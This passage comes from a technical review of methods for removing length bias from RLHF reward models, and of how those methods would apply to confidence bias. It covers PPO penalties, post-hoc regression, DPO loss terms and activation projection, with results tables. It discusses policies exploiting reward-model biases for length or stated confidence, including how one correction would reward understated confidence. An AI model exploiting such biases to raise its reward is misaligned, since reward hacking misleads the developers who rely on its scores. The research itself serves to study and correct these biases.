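where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $N$ is a length that the policy should not exceed, and $s$ is a moving average of how much rewards vary within a batch. A very short response gains almost $s$, a response of length $N$ gains nothing, and a longer one loses reward. Tying the penalty to $s$ keeps it in proportion to the reward model's scale, which a fixed coefficient doesn't do.

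On WebGPT and Stack, policies trained with this penalty failed to improve their reward. On RLCD, average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the simulated judges preferred the result to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tripled the KL penalty, which cut WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 120, and the judges preferred them 45% of the time. Length still rose above the starting model's in every successful run, so these changes slowed the growth but did not remove its cause.

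A flat penalty on stated confidence is the equivalent of a length penalty. PPO-C differs from both because it can raise or lower the reward, depending on the reward model's score for the answer.

### Regressing reward on length

A fixed penalty treats an extra 100 words the same way in every reward model, even one that doesn't favour length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the bias from the scores instead. They assume that the score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature $c$:

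$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

To estimate $b$, they use locally weighted regression to calculate the average reward at each length from a large set of scored responses. For each length, the regression fits a line through the responses closest in length and gives the nearest ones the most weight. They then subtract the fitted value from each score to estimate the true reward. For example, if responses of 1,000 characters average 2 points and those of 500 average 1.4, a 1,000-character response loses 0.6 points relative to a 500-character one.

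The method needs no training and no new labels, and it can process 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the RewardBench score by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for the more biased models. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO, the trained policies also had higher length-controlled win rates.

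Later tests show that the regression has a drawback. Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, and tested the result on RM-Bench. The better response is the more polished one in the easy part of the benchmark and the plainer one in the hard part.

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
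| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The regression gained 30 points on the hard part and lost 29 on the easy part, mostly replacing one set of mistakes with another. The cruder penalty did better overall. The regression also had mixed results when Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on FsfairX's preferences. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 43.1%, but lowered the ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 47.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.64 to 7.44.

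In more recent work, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) try to fit the bias more flexibly during training. They object that earlier methods either ignore the shape of the bias or assume it is a straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small model to predict its reward from length alone, and finally use the fitted curve to separate length from reward in the reward model.

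A flexible curve would also be useful for confidence, because the older OpenAssistant model preferred plain openings to both doubtful and certain ones, and a straight line can't describe that pattern. But fitting the average reward more closely doesn't help if part of that average is worth keeping.

### What happens when a developer regresses out confidence

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. This assumption matters much more for confidence than for length. Applied to confidence, it means that confident and doubtful answers are equally good on average, which is false by definition for a well-calibrated policy, because its confident answers are correct more often than its doubtful ones.

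Suppose 90% of the answers a policy marks "Confidence: 9" are right, as are 30% of those it marks "Confidence: 3". The reward model gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an unearned 0.05 for each point of stated confidence. Answers marked 9 then receive an average reward of 1.35, and answers marked 3 receive 0.45. The regression subtracts these averages.

| Response | Original reward | After regression | With only the bonus removed |
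|---|---|---|---|
| Right, marked 9 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Wrong, marked 9 | 0.45 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Right, marked 3 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Wrong, marked 3 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 |

The original reward model scored a confident right answer 0.30 higher than a doubtful one. Average reward differed by 0.90 between confident and doubtful answers, but only 0.30 of that was bias. The other 0.60 came from confident answers being right more often. The regression cannot separate the two, so it removes the full 0.90 and leaves a confident right answer 0.60 below a doubtful one.

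The regression would also reward the policy for understating its confidence. If stated confidence $c$ runs from 0 to 1 and accuracy at each level equals $c$, the regression subtracts $c$ for accuracy as well as the bonus. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p - c$, which is highest at $c = 0$. A perfectly calibrated policy could therefore get more reward by stating zero confidence. The method would do more harm to policies whose confidence is more informative, even though they need less correction.

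Confidence-contrast pairs would correct the estimate, as they would for ODIN's loss. In the example, the copies marked 9 would average exactly 0.30 more than the copies marked 3, and subtracting this difference would meet the neutral target without an answer key. For numerical confidence scores, it is simpler to delete the number before scoring, as PPO-C does, so the corrected regression would be more useful for hedges.

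The method's other two assumptions are also less likely to hold for confidence cues. It needs plenty of responses at every level of the feature, but a policy that writes "Confidence: 10" almost every time produces hardly any at 3. It also assumes that the bias changes gradually, whereas Fein and colleagues found that some reward models are biased towards particular points on a numerical scale. A smooth curve would spread a bonus for one number across neighbouring numbers.

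### Length terms in DPO

In DPO, the length fix goes into the loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length penalty to the reward that DPO implicitly optimises. The effect is easy to derive. If the policy should maximise $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ instead of $r(x,y)$, solving for $r$ as before leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$, and the loss on a pair becomes

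$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right)$$

At the start of training, the two log-ratios are zero. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer. The length term is then 1, so the loss gives the chosen response a probability of 0.73, and the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the length term. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

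Lamparth and colleagues list this method among five published length corrections that lowered true quality in at least one reported setting. A follow-up, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how the loss calculates a response's likelihood so that length counts for less. It reports responses 10% to 40% shorter and better performance than existing methods, especially on reasoning.

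Replacing length with stated confidence in this loss would usually have no effect, because ordinary preference pairs contain no confidence scores and the extra term would be zero. CDPO adds confidence scores to the pairs. It also lets the preferred level of confidence depend on whether people chose the response, which a single coefficient can't do. In this respect, the confidence method is more developed than the length method.

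### When the correction goes too far

Several current reward models have the opposite of length bias and favour shorter responses. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a right answer and a wrong answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then rewrote the right one at 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or long. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer, before and after Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from its activations.

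| Reward model | Shorter right answer preferred | Longer right answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model favors longer answers. It couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it preferred the right answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models all did worse when the right answer was longer. The Allen Institute model's accuracy fell by 25 points, and it preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one in 44% of comparisons.

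Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to discourage verbosity. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues didn't compare the same model with and without the curation. A rewrite that nearly triples an answer's length may also add padding or mistakes, so part of the penalty could be justified.

The problem is easy to miss in a general benchmark. On RewardBench2, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer responses overall, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who looked only at those correlations would conclude that the models needed a stronger length penalty, but adding one would make the maths results worse.

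A confidence correction could overshoot in the same way and make a reward model score a hedged wrong answer above a plain right one. Fein and colleagues' version of the ordering test compares hedged right answers with plain wrong ones, so it wouldn't catch this. A developer should also compare plain right answers with hedged wrong ones, and repeat that comparison on easy questions, where hedging is least justified.

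### Results for the length direction

Fein and colleagues define the length direction as the average difference in activations between the longer and shorter right answers. Removing it works whether a model favours or penalises length, because the projection removes the component whatever its sign. This left accuracy on the shorter answers almost unchanged in the newer models and cut the accuracy gap between the longer and shorter versions from 25 points to about 6 for the Allen Institute model. It helped Skywork-Llama-8B least, narrowing the gap from 7.5 points to 5.5. For DeBERTa, it brought accuracy on the longer answers back to chance, which is the right result for a model that was only responding to length.

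Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, whereas removing the hedging direction barely lowered it. A single direction also captures length less completely than it captures hedging. After Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, new classifiers for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B still had a 0.77 chance of scoring a random long answer above a random short one, compared with 0.52 for hedging in the same model.

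The best-of-N tests are the most informative because they use the reward model to select answers. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses and the reward model picked one. Fein and colleagues compared their method with Huang and colleagues' regression. The table shows averages over the five reward models, and the correlations are absolute values, so zero is best.

| Measure | Original | Regression | Length direction removed |
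|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval: reward–length correlation within each prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled win rate against the original | n/a | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K: reward–length correlation within each question | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K: accuracy of the selected answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Removing the direction did better on all four measures, but the practical gains are small. The improvement in GSM8K accuracy came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the edited Allen Institute model won only 46.2% of the time, significantly worse than the original. Fein and colleagues also had to build a new direction for AlpacaEval from each prompt's longest and shortest responses, so one length direction may not work for every kind of task.

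The regression failed to reduce length bias among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares. The correlation between reward and length rose slightly there, although the average correlation across all AlpacaEval prompts together fell from 0.316 to 0.037. This could happen if a reward model ignores length among answers to the same question, but hard questions attract longer answers and lower scores. Longer answers then score lower when all questions are pooled, so the regression adds a bonus for length that makes the model favour long answers to every question. The GSM8K results fit this explanation, since all four newer models had almost no length preference within a question before the regression and a positive one afterwards.

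The same mistake can happen with confidence, because easy questions may get both confident answers and high scores. This is another reason to measure confidence bias on copies of the same answer that differ only in how confident they sound.

### What carries over to confidence

The most useful lesson from work on length bias is to test both directions of the bias, within each prompt, on responses that the reward model helped select or that come from a model it helped train. The methods themselves transfer less well to confidence. Every length method here either counts tokens or characters or relies on a small model to detect length without help. To measure confidence, a developer must parse a number or judge the wording, and any mistakes in doing so carry over into the correction.

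The target also differs. Holding the reward constant across lengths is usually a sensible aim, even though a longer answer may contain more information. Holding it constant across levels of confidence achieves only the neutral target. The conditional target requires some evidence about whether each answer is right, which no length method needs.

Researchers also have a standard way to check length fixes, called the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts a judge's choices between two models' answers partly from the difference in length, then use it to estimate how often one model would win if the lengths were equal. The adjustment comes from all the prompts together, so it can be wrong for a particular prompt, but it gives papers a common measure.

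There seems to be no standard equivalent for confidence. A developer could add stated confidence to the same regression, but the result would estimate which model would win if both sounded equally sure, so a policy that expressed doubt only when it was wrong would get no credit for doing so. Accuracy, ECE and AUC on questions with known answers are better measures. Developers should report them for length corrections too, since Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can make a policy more confident.

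The table compares the evidence for each approach. The last column lists what a confidence version needs beyond ordinary preference pairs.

| Method | Evidence on length | Evidence on confidence | Extra labels for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Removed the correlation on two of three datasets but cost 7 to 9 points of accuracy (Singhal and colleagues) | None | Which responses hedge |
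| Added or edited pairs | RewardBench accuracy up from 80.6% to 84.2% with RRM | PPO-M had lower ECE than PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, with little gain in AUC | None for confidence scores; known answers for hedges |
| Separate expert or head | Prevented 51% to 70% of added length (Shen and colleagues); ODIN cut the correlation from 0.42 to 0.01 | None | A confidence rating for every response |
| Penalty during PPO | Shorter responses on one dataset, failed training on two (Singhal and colleagues) | PPO-C had lower ECE than PPO in 24 of 24 comparisons, with little gain in AUC | None if the policy states a score |
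| Regression on scores | RewardBench up 3.11 points on average over 33 models (Huang and colleagues), but no improvement within prompts | None | Copies at several confidence levels for the neutral target; known answers for the conditional one |
| Change to the DPO loss | Responses 10% to 40% shorter (*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*) | CDPO had lower ECE than DPO in 23 of 24 comparisons and higher AUC in all 24 | None for confidence scores |
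| Projection | Smaller gap between long and short answers in five reward models; small best-of-N gains (Fein and colleagues) | Hedging penalty nearly gone in five reward models; mixed results for labels; no trained policy | Plain and hedged copies, plus known answers to choose the strength |
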